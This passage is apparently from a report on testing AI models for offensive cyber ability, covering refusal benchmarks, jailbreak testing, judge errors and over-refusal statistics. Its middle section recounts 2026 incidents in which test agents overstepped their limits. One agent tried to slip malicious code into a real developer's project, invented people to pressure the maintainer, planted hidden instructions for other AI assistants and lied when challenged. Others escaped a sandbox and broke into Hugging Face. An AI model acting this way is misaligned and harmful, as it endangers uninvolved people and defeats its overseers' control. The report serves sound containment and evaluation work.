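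A test can check the effects of every step. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) gave each task a validation signal, such as a protected file having been read or an agent running under an administrator's account. A model acting as judge compared the logs with the signal and decided whether the task had been met. The team checked its verdicts by hand for the plans that experts had written. These checks matter because the judge and the attacker were the same underlying model and might share the same misunderstandings. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), which builds on that system, has a validator that checks output, exit status and side effects against a success criterion.

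Even good checks on each step don't show whether the attack succeeded. In one of Mamun and colleagues' runs, the agent never obtained the administrator's credentials, a step in its own plan, but it found another route and read the protected file. It completed 19 of 20 tasks and achieved the whole objective. Testers should record both how many tasks the agent completed and whether it achieved the objective, because a plan can also fail at the end after nearly every step has passed.

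### What the record omits about the victim

Every step also needs a suitable machine to run on, and the public record contains little detail about the victim's machine. *AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) measured how much of a test environment, or "system under test" (SUT), can be derived from ATT&CK's structured data. All 691 techniques examined have an operating system or platform label, but none has an entry in the field for detailed system requirements. Of the 784 entries for malware and tools, 97.6 per cent have no version number. Only 5 of 52 campaigns (9.6 per cent) include the identifier of a specific known vulnerability.

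The researchers then looked at 139 elements of the labs they had specified for 20 campaigns. ATT&CK's data supported 34, and the researchers' software filled in another 23 from vague hints. Analysts had to invent the other 82, or 59 per cent, including the layout of the networks and all the files placed on the machines for an attacker to find.

As a result, several different labs can fit the same record equally well. Barbieri and colleagues showed this by running one attack sequence against two remote login programs, and another against two web servers. Both versions worked each time, and nothing in the record favoured one over the other. But a model that has to write its own commands may find one lab much easier than another, so two teams could follow the same source faithfully and report different scores.

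These figures describe ATT&CK's database, not the prose reports behind it, which often contain more detail. The Korean reports, for example, include file paths and commands. But someone still had to write the network description for Choi and colleagues' system and set up the services each report required. For one report, that description included a working login, the address that accepted uploads, the tools on the attacker's server and the folder holding the files to steal. A real intruder would have had to discover much of this, so the task was easier than the original attack.

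The structured data also leaves out much of how an attack unfolded. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX* (Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues, 2025) found that it lacks the order of the steps, their dependencies, the settings the attacker used and any criterion for success. (STIX is a machine-readable format for sharing threat data.) The team had to arrange techniques by tactic, from scouting to final damage, and warns against treating this as the order in which the attack happened. When language models filled in the missing details, their procedures ran without human help for 38 of 101 techniques. Most of the others failed because of minor configuration errors, and many worked after manual correction.

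Testers can't remove this uncertainty, but for each task they should note which details come from the report and which they made up. It also helps to run the same task in two labs that are both consistent with what was reported, since a score that changes a lot between them reflects the lab as much as the model.

### Hand-built or generated plans

Generated plans are much faster to draft than hand-built ones. Choi and colleagues' system took about three minutes and $0.35 in model fees per report to write and repair a plan, not counting the labour of building and describing the lab. AURORA takes half an hour to two hours to plan a chain of about 50 steps. By Wang and colleagues' count, MITRE's annual evaluations of security products had produced 17 hand-built chains from 15 groups over eight years. Choi and colleagues put the manual rate at one scenario every 5.1 months, but that figure is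 the publication period divided by the number of scenarios, not a measure of working time.

Generation also gives wider coverage. Wang and colleagues produced chains from 250 reports, using a library that covers 327 ATT&CK techniques, compared with 152 in MITRE's evaluations. This helps a team that needs many varied tasks, or new ones that a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

The case for fidelity is more mixed. Experts can notice when a step makes no sense, though they sometimes miss one, as in the FIN7 example. Automatic systems fill gaps in a report with whatever they have available. When a report on the Phobos ransomware mentioned a malware loader that AURORA lacked, the planner used a different tool. For Silver Fox, an attacker group active since 2024, the researchers had only three documented steps, and AURORA added nine to make a complete attack. The result may be a sensible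 test, but nine of its twelve steps are not based on documented Silver Fox activity.

Both methods are biased towards attacks that somebody detected and wrote up. According to Ferraz and colleagues, only 43 per cent of ATT&CK's techniques appear in any of its recorded campaigns, and a campaign entry covers only what one investigation observed. Using several reports on the same campaign helps. Haque and colleagues found that it raised F1 by about 26 per cent compared with single reports, with most methods levelling off after 5 to 15 reports. Generation may also favour attacks with long, detailed reports, because those produce the plans that run.

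For testing a model, it makes sense to generate draft tasks and have a person check them. The person should compare each step with the source, remove placeholders and write a check on the step's effect. Generated tasks also need a trial run with hand-written commands, because otherwise a failure caused by a badly built task looks the same as a failure by the model. A few hand-built plans are still worth the effort when the claim concerns one particular attacker, since a generated plan may contain mostly generic steps.

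## Containing the test and getting permission to run it

Testers have to run attack code or give a model the means to attack something, so they need a set-up that keeps the effects away from outsiders. They also need permission from the model's provider and from the owner of every system involved. Several evaluations in the summer of 2026 failed to contain the effects. One of the best-documented failures happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

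### The incident at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks), one of them new. The agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a hidden flag. They ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems.

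For the test, AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI (2026), but it gave no rules for using the internet.

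Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of them belonged to one sequence that lasted about 34 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a software project whose name matched one of them. A second coincidence, an email domain that also appeared in the agent's network records, led it to another developer, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Neither developer had any connection to AISI. The agent planned to get malicious code into one developer's software and wait for a machine in the range to install the update.

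The agent submitted the code to the project on GitHub, a site where developers share software, along with a genuine bug fix. It then invented people to press the maintainer into accepting the code, and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and used a second account to vouch for the first. The maintainer refused the code. Another outsider tested one of the agent's scripts in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) describes.

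Agents in other runs left accounts and instructions in public places, where later agents found and used them. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding exploit code reachable from the public internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

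AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It then searched all 122 runs with automated scans and expert review. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

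### Causes and limits of the evidence

AISI names several contributing causes. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without going outside its scope. The agents had open internet access, nobody had built live monitoring for the evaluation, and no instruction ruled out deceiving people. The faulty prompt is only a partial explanation, because some agents did the same even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

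The open network and disabled filters made the attacks possible, and Willison found them unsurprising for that reason, but the choice of model mattered too. A follow-up for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), put eight models through the same 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer. Some of the low rates may understate how often the models would do this outside a test, since Anthropic's newer models more often reasoned that they might be in a test of their conduct.

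The incident supports only weak comparisons. AISI's counts imply that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of scope, against 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, but The Hacker News points out that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent, because agents reused what others had left behind. AISI cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

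It also cannot establish for certain what the main agent took to be real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably genuine, although it went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise. When Järviniemi and colleagues later asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human developers use such assistants. All the reasons the team classed as invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would also let the attack continue.

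AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

An OpenAI evaluation also reached real systems, as AISI's had. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym in an environment meant to be isolated. *AI Safety* (2026), summarising OpenAI's account, reports that the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that installed software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for solutions to the tasks.

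Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and blamed a misconfigured test environment at an outside company, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. OpenAI reported a similar failure at Irregular, one of its outside testers, where the model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target.

| Evaluation | Internet access | How the agents left the intended scope |
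|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | Open on purpose | Neither the instructions nor the network limited what they did online |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | Closed, apart from a package service | They exploited a flaw in the service |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Open by mistake | They had been told they were offline, and no rule limited where they could search |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Open by mistake | The target's invented name matched a real domain |

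The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating such events as one kind of failure will lead to the wrong remedy. Clearer instructions would not have fixed OpenAI's package service, and a stronger sandbox would have made little difference at AISI, because no agent there tried to break out.

### A containment procedure

A team can guard against all of these failures with seven measures. Most of these measures make the test less like a real attack, so the team should report which ones it used alongside the score.

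**Isolated machines.** Attack code should run only on virtual machines with no route to the internet or the testers' own network. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the scaffold (the software that connects it to its tools) should pass only commands in and results out. Before each batch of runs, the team should try to reach an outside address from the virtual machines and confirm that it can't. This check would probably have exposed the misconfigurations in the table, though not the flaw in OpenAI's package service.

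Anthropic now expects outside testers to have the model look for hidden flaws in the sandbox under close supervision, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Isolation makes some attacks and defences behave unnaturally. Malware that relies on an outside server cannot reach it, and security products that consult their vendor's cloud service may detect less.

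**Restored snapshots.** A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's state. If testers restore it before every run, each model starts from the same point and can't benefit from an earlier agent's work, as one model did in Sperisen and colleagues' trial. Snapshots would not have prevented this at AISI, where agents had left their accounts and notes on public websites. A freshly restored machine also lacks the clutter of a working office computer, and restoring it cuts short any attack that depends on staying hidden for weeks, unless the team saves the machine's state between stages.

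Instead of connecting to the internet, the range can have its own mail server, code-hosting site and store of downloadable tools. Read-only copies of online tools are safer than access to a list of approved websites, because the list might include GitHub, which was a useful source of tools but also the place where the Mythos 5 agent attacked. Invented companies should use domain names ending in .test, which nobody can register.

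This measure can reduce realism the most. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did so in 24 per cent. The figure was below 10 per cent for the other models. A language model was inventing the results in those scenarios, so a range that runs real software may be harder to recognise as a simulation. A model that notices the simulation may attack more freely, or more cautiously if it suspects a test of its conduct, so its score could be too high or too low.

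**Live monitoring.** At AISI, the alert came on 28 July, up to three days after the first unsanctioned actions. Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. CNA quotes the company as saying the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A monitor for these tests can't treat hacking as suspicious, because the agent has been told to hack. It should check where the traffic goes, whose passwords the agent uses and whether a real person is about to receive a message. It should not rely on the model's explanations. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Monitoring barely changes the attack unless a false alarm ends a valid run and removes its result.

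The prompt should list the systems the agent may touch and forbid everything else, including contact with real people. A list of prohibited targets is not enough, because nobody would think to include an unrelated software developer.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much a written prohibition helps. They replayed the July incident from just before the agent submitted its code, using simulated tools and an edited version of the agent's summary of its earlier work. After 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 samples. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The explicit rule made a large difference, but a 12 per cent failure rate is too high for the rule to replace network controls. The rule might have worked differently in the opening prompt than in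 a summary. Such a rule also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have no such limits, and a detailed scope can hint at the intended route.

As a solvability check, a person should complete each task by the intended route, using the same prompt, machine and permissions as the model. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the Hugging Face incident offline, with tasks that half the agents could not finish. Stuck agents asked for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. When the configuration did not list the board, none of 70 agents posted there, so whether they posted also depended on what they could see. The check makes the test easier than a real attack, where some targets have no way in and a sensible attacker gives up.

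Before the first run, the team should write down what ends a run and who can end it. Traffic to an outside address, use of a real person's credentials, or an attempt to leave the sandbox should stop the whole batch, since other agents may be doing the same thing. The rule should also limit time and spending. These limits can make a model look less capable than it is, and AISI has found that raising the caps on computing changes how capable agents appear. The team should therefore record runs that hit a limit separately from ordinary failures.

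The effort put into containment should match what the test is meant to show. In the LAMEHUG example, the model gets one request and returns a few commands, so an offline machine, a snapshot and a set of harmless documents cover most of the risk. An agent that runs for days and chooses its own steps needs all seven measures.

### Who may run such tests

Testers need consent from whoever owns the target machines, and often from the cloud company that hosts them. A contract with the model's developer does not give them permission to involve anyone else. In July, the agents targeted software developers who had never agreed to take part, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

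It also needs access to the model on terms that allow the work. Hosted models come with usage policies, and filters enforce part of them. Anthropic has published unusually detailed categories for the filters on its model Claude Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware, evading security software, building C2 | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
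| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Reverse engineering malware, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

Under these rules, an ordinary customer could test whether Fable 5 can analyse malicious code, but not whether it can write it. The filters would apply even to a red team with a signed client contract. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but it blocks these techniques because attackers gain much more from them. A test through an ordinary account would mostly measure the filters rather than the model.

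Models that people download and run themselves have no such filter on a provider's server, but their licences may still restrict testing. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3 lists creating malicious code among the prohibited ways to break the law or violate others' rights. A researcher could argue that contained research does neither, but the clause makes no exception for it. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem with Llama because they were testing for Meta. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the model that LAMEHUG used, has the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict the purpose of use. Criminals can ignore licences, so a research team that follows them may be unable to test a model that attackers already use. The team should get written permission from the developer or choose a model with a more permissive licence, and report which it did.

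Security workers can also apply to verified-access programmes, in which the provider checks who applicants are and gives approved users capabilities that it withholds from the public. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access programme after the July break-in, according to the security training company SANS. Anthropic sells Mythos 5 as a restricted model for cyber security work. These programmes suit a company's own red team, but their terms might not permit a published comparison of models, so researchers should confirm that they can publish before they start.

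A few evaluators have agreements that let them turn the filters off. Country News reports that AISI gets its access under voluntary agreements with the major developers. The configurations it tested in July are not for sale. OpenAI responded to the incidents by reviewing how it agrees on the scope of tests with outside testers, handles their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for credentials, monitoring and stopping a test. These points belong in the agreement, along with a deadline for reporting an incident and the names of the people to call.

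Evaluators and developers may still disagree about whether tests should allow internet access. ITPro reports that Anthropic will require outside testers to use hardened sandboxes without internet access. AISI now wants a specific justification for allowing access, but has not ruled it out because it wants its tests to stay realistic. An offline test is the safer default, particularly for single scripts. But its results are harder to apply to an attacker who can search for tools and documentation during an intrusion, and a developer that insists on offline testing also limits what outside evaluators can learn about its model.

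## Testing whether a model agrees to write malicious code

Testers can check whether a model will agree to write malicious code without running any of the code. They send the model a set of harmful requests, and a person or a second model judges whether each reply is a refusal or an attempt to help. The refusal rate is easy to measure, but it varies with the wording of the requests, the effort put into them, the judge, and the system that replied.

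### Requests, replies and a judge

Meta set the pattern in December 2023 with the first edition of CyberSecEval, whose third edition included the volunteers' trial on Hack The Box. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) describes how offensive-security engineers wrote sentence fragments, some of which referred to attackers' techniques. Software joined the fragments in every combination, and Llama-70b-chat, a Meta model, rewrote the results to make them more varied. The finished set had 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten ATT&CK categories, such as lateral movement and exfiltration.

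Each model answered every request three times. A pattern matcher picked out the obvious refusals by searching the text of each reply. Llama-70b-chat then explained what each remaining reply would mean for an attack, and CodeLlama-13b decided whether it would help the attacker. The seven models tested, from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families, gave replies that would help an attacker in 52 per cent of cases.

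The team checked 465 replies by hand. When the automated judge called a reply helpful to an attacker, it was right 94 per cent of the time, but it found only 84 per cent of the replies that were helpful. If those error rates held across the whole test, the true share of helpful replies was nearer 58 per cent.

The Code Llama models complied more often than the Llama 2 models. Meta suggested that this was because the Code Llama models were better at coding and might have had less safety training. The test can't separate these explanations, because it counted only useful replies as compliance. A model that agreed to help but gave a useless reply would have scored as safe.

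### How the request sets developed

Later teams changed the form of the requests. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) draws on 392 GitHub repositories that matched searches for malware. It contains 282 requests that describe a program in words and 191 that supply malicious code and ask the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. Of the requests in words, 80 use openly malicious terms and 102 do not. The other 100 add a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

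Eleven models refused 60.80 per cent of requests with openly malicious terms, 28.43 per cent of those without such terms, and 11.52 per cent of requests that came with code. The overall refusal rate of 28.71 per cent therefore depends on the mix of requests. The same models would have refused about 26 per cent overall if equal numbers of requests had been in words and in code.

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the test to coding agents. In 4,050 cases, the user asks an agent to carry out a risky operation, and a script checks whether the agent rejected the request, tried and failed, or succeeded. In a separate set of 160 requests, the user gives the agent a part-written function to complete as malware from one of eight families. GPT-4 grades these replies from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (complete code).

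The nine models that received the malware requests refused 43 per cent of them on average when they simply answered, and 30 per cent when they could also compile and revise their code. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell most, from 87.5 to 30.6 per cent, while Claude Opus refused nearly everything in both set-ups. In the second set-up, the models also saw the judge's score and comments between attempts, which a real attacker's software might not provide, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the tools.

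*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents MalwareBench, which concentrates on jailbreaks. Experts wrote 320 requests covering 29 kinds of malicious function, and the team rewrote each with 11 published jailbreak methods to produce 3,520 prompts. According to the paper's summary, 29 models refused an average of 60.93 per cent of the plain requests and 39.92 per cent of the jailbreak prompts. However, the main results give an average of 49.65 per cent for the jailbreak prompts, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

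| Test | Requests | Models | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval (2023) | 1,000 | 7 | 52% of replies would help an attacker |
| RMCBench (2024) | 473 | 11 | 28.71% refused |
| RedCode, malware requests (2024) | 160 | 9 | 43% refused by plain models, 30% by agents |
| MalwareBench (2025) | 3,520 | 29 | 49.65% refused under jailbreaks |

These figures don't form a trend. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 such sets, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and concluded that the sets' refusal rates measure different things. One reason is that some sets mix requests for code with requests for explanations. In Young and Moody's own unpublished benchmark, 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but were more willing to write the matching code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across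 models.

The 13 sets also contain few requests about supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust. The Mythos 5 agent attempted this kind of attack on a real developer during AISI's test. A model could therefore do well on most of these sets without facing the request that matters most to a particular team.

### Current practice: refusals inside a coding agent

Anthropic now tests refusals inside Claude Code. One set has 61 requests that break Anthropic's usage policy, such as creating malware or software for monitoring people without their consent. Another has 61 requests that Claude should help with, some benign and others dual-use (useful to both defenders and attackers), such as analysing the output of a penetration test.

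Each model gets the standard Claude Code tools and instructions and faces every request ten times, making 1,220 replies in all. The filters that surround the released product are off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives these results:

| Requests | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, refused | 90.3% | 90.7% | 83.6% | 90.7% |
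| Dual-use and benign, assisted | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the Mythos 5.1 column describes both of them without their filters.

The difference between 90.3 and 90.7 per cent is two or three replies out of 610, which is too small to be useful to a buyer. The gap for Opus 5, which has a lower rate, is larger, at about 100 compliant replies against 59 for Mythos 5.1. But ten replies to the same request are likely to be similar, so the evidence is closer to 61 observations than to 610. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this table and doesn't say who or what scored the replies.

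Opus 5 also had the best result in a related test of 112 harmful tasks carried out by operating a computer, refusing 93.75 per cent of them, compared with 85.71 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A coding agent's refusal rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for the model in other settings. In a separate audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. That matters in security work, where the same request may be legal or criminal depending on whether the user has permission.

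Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), these models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, so their refusal rates in tests may overstate how often they refuse real users.

### Reading the two rates together

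Over-refusal is declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Young and Moody trace its formal measurement in this field to the second edition of CyberSecEval, in 2024, which introduced a False Refusal Rate for harmless security requests. A refusal rate on malicious requests means little without a false refusal rate. Four imaginary models, each given 100 malicious and 100 legitimate requests, illustrate this.

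| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 |
| Helps everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Cautious | 97 | 70 |
| Selective | 90 | 98 |

A ranking by refusals alone puts the model that refuses everything first, although nobody could use it. The cautious model comes second because it refuses seven more requests than the selective one.

The number of legitimate requests refused in exchange for those seven refusals depends on how common malicious requests are. A test set is usually half malicious, but most people who ask for security help are probably not attackers. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are malicious and both models behave as they did in the test. The cautious model refuses 97 malicious requests and 2,970 legitimate ones, while the selective model refuses 90 malicious requests and 198 legitimate ones. The cautious model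 therefore refuses seven more malicious requests and 2,772 more legitimate ones.

This trade-off could still be worthwhile if one of those seven requests would have led to a serious attack. Anthropic accepts a similar trade-off in Fable 5.1, whose filters block some harmless work because the model's cyber abilities have grown. The balance can also shift between versions. In tests with Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often.

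The legitimate requests have to be hard enough to reveal differences between models, because nearly every model will help with all the plainly harmless ones. All four Claude models in Anthropic's table assisted with at least 96.9 per cent of the legitimate requests, so that half of the test now does little to distinguish them. Borderline requests would be more informative, provided that several people with security experience first agreed on whether each one was legitimate.

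### What jailbreak testing adds

Testing a model with one plain request simulates an attacker who accepts the first answer. Jailbreak testers act more like a persistent attacker, rephrasing the request, trying again or continuing the conversation, and they record how much effort it takes to get a harmful reply.

A high refusal rate against one jailbreak method may mean only that the testers chose the wrong method. ChatGPT-3.5 refused 22.55 per cent of the RMCBench requests that had no openly malicious terms, but only 4.00 per cent of the requests with ready-made jailbreaks. Six of the other ten models refused more often when the jailbreak was present. Chen and colleagues think that the jailbreaks worked best on ChatGPT-3.5 because they were mostly designed for it. Li and colleagues also found that the most effective method varied from model to model.

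Longer interactions can matter as much as the wording of a request. Young and Moody report that on MOCHA, a 2025 set that includes conversations over several turns, one model's refusal rate was 54.1 points lower in those conversations than on single requests. They also report that in JAWS-Bench, another 2025 set, putting a model inside a coding agent raised the success rate of attacks by about 1.6 times. Refusal rates on single requests are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in either situation.

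Anyone reporting a serious attempt to get past a model's refusals should say how much effort they spent. In June 2026, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing, including an outside bug bounty, had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning no single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate on a fixed list of requests. However, a narrower method might still have worked on one kind of request, and 5,000 hours of testing might have produced a universal jailbreak.

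ACS's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* quotes Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, who expects such safeguards to fail against even a lazy attacker, based on the record of earlier models. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tried Fable 5 itself on authorised attack work over many turns and found that its safeguard held, but one person's early trial can't show how well it will hold against thousands of users.

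Even without a jailbreak, an attacker can repeat a refused request. Anthropic's score of 90.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 means that about 59 of 610 replies complied, but it does not show how much repetition would help. The model might comply every time with about six of the 61 requests and never with the rest, in which case repeating a refused request would gain the attacker nothing. Or it might have the same 9.7 per cent chance of complying with every request. In that case, if each try were independent, an attacker who asked ten times would get at least one compliant reply with a probability of 1 − 0.903¹⁰, or about 64 per cent. Results for each request would show which case is closer to the truth, and Anthropic should have them because it runs every request ten times.

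### Judges that mislabel replies

CyberSecEval's judge missed about one harmful reply in six. Other studies show that the size and direction of such errors depend on the judge.

To check the GPT-4 judge that Chen and colleagues used for RMCBench, two of them labelled 269 replies as refusals, harmful or unclear. GPT-4 recognised all 60 refusals and all but three of the 171 harmful replies. But it also called 27 of the 38 unclear replies, such as meaningless fragments of code, harmful. Counting the replies that GPT-4 called harmful would therefore have exaggerated the danger. The researchers report refusals instead, which GPT-4 identified much more accurately.

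In MalwareBench, three judge models scored the same replies very differently. The average refusal rate under jailbreaks was 45.05 per cent with GPT-4o as judge, 63.20 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 40.68 per cent with Llama 3.3. The published 49.65 per cent is the mean of the three.

Li and colleagues had experts label 300 replies. Comparing the judges with these labels suggests that GPT-4o-mini's figure is so high because it wrongly labelled answers as refusals in about 25 per cent of the sample, against about 7 per cent for GPT-4o. Correcting each judge's figure for errors in both directions brings these two close to 40 per cent but raises Llama 3.3's to about 48 per cent. Averaging the judges' figures doesn't remove the errors, and a study with a single judge might never have revealed them.

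Young and Moody found that none of the 13 sets reported a standard measure of agreement between several raters, such as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They recommend a panel of judge models from different companies, which also reduces a judge's bias towards replies from its own family of models. That bias is a risk in CyberSecEval, where Llama models judged other Llama models. The judges on a panel can still make the same mistake, so testers also need human-labelled replies, preferably some from every model in the comparison.

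### Compliant replies with useless code

A model can accept a harmful request and return nothing useful. In MalwareBench, CodeGeeX2, a small coding model with six billion parameters, refused 64.70 per cent of requests on average, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 61.25 per cent. Counting refusals as 0, its average quality score was 0.55 out of 4, against 1.30 for Claude. Without the refusals, the averages work out at about 1.6 and 3.4. CodeGen-Multi, with only 350 million parameters, "refused" 43 per cent of requests according to GPT-4o and 81 per cent according to GPT-4o-mini.

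Small models like these often produce irrelevant text because they don't understand the request. Li and colleagues call this "passive defence". It protects nobody once the developer releases a more capable version, so the judge should not record it as a refusal.

The opposite mistake is to treat every attempt to help as a dangerous reply. Scales such as those in RedCode and MalwareBench deal with both mistakes by giving separate grades to refusals, irrelevant replies, partial answers and complete code. Even the top grade is only a judge's opinion of the text, so testers have to run the code to learn whether it works.

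### When a filter or another model answers

When the filters on Fable 5 flagged a request about cyber security, Anthropic's service passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. The safeguard held in O'Reilly's test because the service passed every turn of the attack work to Opus 4.8. The trial is therefore evidence about the filters and Opus 4.8's replies, but not about what Fable 5 would have written.

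The result can depend heavily on how evaluators count such replies. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 per cent, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to ninety-fourth.

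The same problem affects tests that use malicious requests. Suppose testers send 100 requests through an ordinary account. The filter diverts 80 of them to the older model, which refuses 60 and complies with 20. The newer model receives the other 20 and refuses 18.

| What the testers count | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Every diverted request as a refusal | 98% |
| Only the requests that the newer model answered | 90% |
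| The final reply that the user received | 78% |

The last figure is the right one for a claim about the product, because the user's risk comes from the reply they receive. None of the three is a sound estimate of how often the newer model itself would comply. Even the 90 per cent comes only from requests that the filter let through, which are unlikely to be typical. Testing the model itself requires access without the filters, under the kind of agreement that AISI has.

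Filters can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new filter that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 had about 60 per cent fewer blocks on cyber security requests than Fable 5.1. Two teams could therefore test the same requests a few months apart and report very different rates of over-refusal. A usable record includes the date, the model that answered each request and whether a filter flagged it.

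## Testing whether the code a model writes works

Testers have to decide what counts as success before they run a model's code if the results are to support a claim about ability. They can require that generated malware behave like the real malware it imitates. The University of Naples group that tested single PowerShell commands in 2024 later applied this idea to whole scripts. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) gave models plain-language descriptions of real malware, ran the resulting code and the originals in identical machines, and compared the traces they left.

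### The PowerShell dataset

The dataset, PSStrikes, has 1,944 samples. Of these, 1,127 are the one-line commands from the 2024 study. The other 817 are scripts from public malware collections, penetration-testing toolkits and a set that a security company found in business networks. The team limited scripts to about 250 lines so that each would fit into the 4,096 tokens a small model can handle at once.

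Malware authors often scramble their code to hide its purpose. The team undid this obfuscation because a model trained on scrambled scripts would have to learn to write malware and disguise it at the same time. A detection tool initially flagged a quarter of the collected scripts as obfuscated. After automatic and manual cleaning, it still flagged 13, which the team dropped.

Two junior analysts, with help from a language model, then described each script in plain language. Each description briefly summarises the script's purpose and lists its steps, including the Windows features and files involved. The analysts checked each other's work and accepted 87 per cent of the descriptions at first review. The lead author settled the rest.

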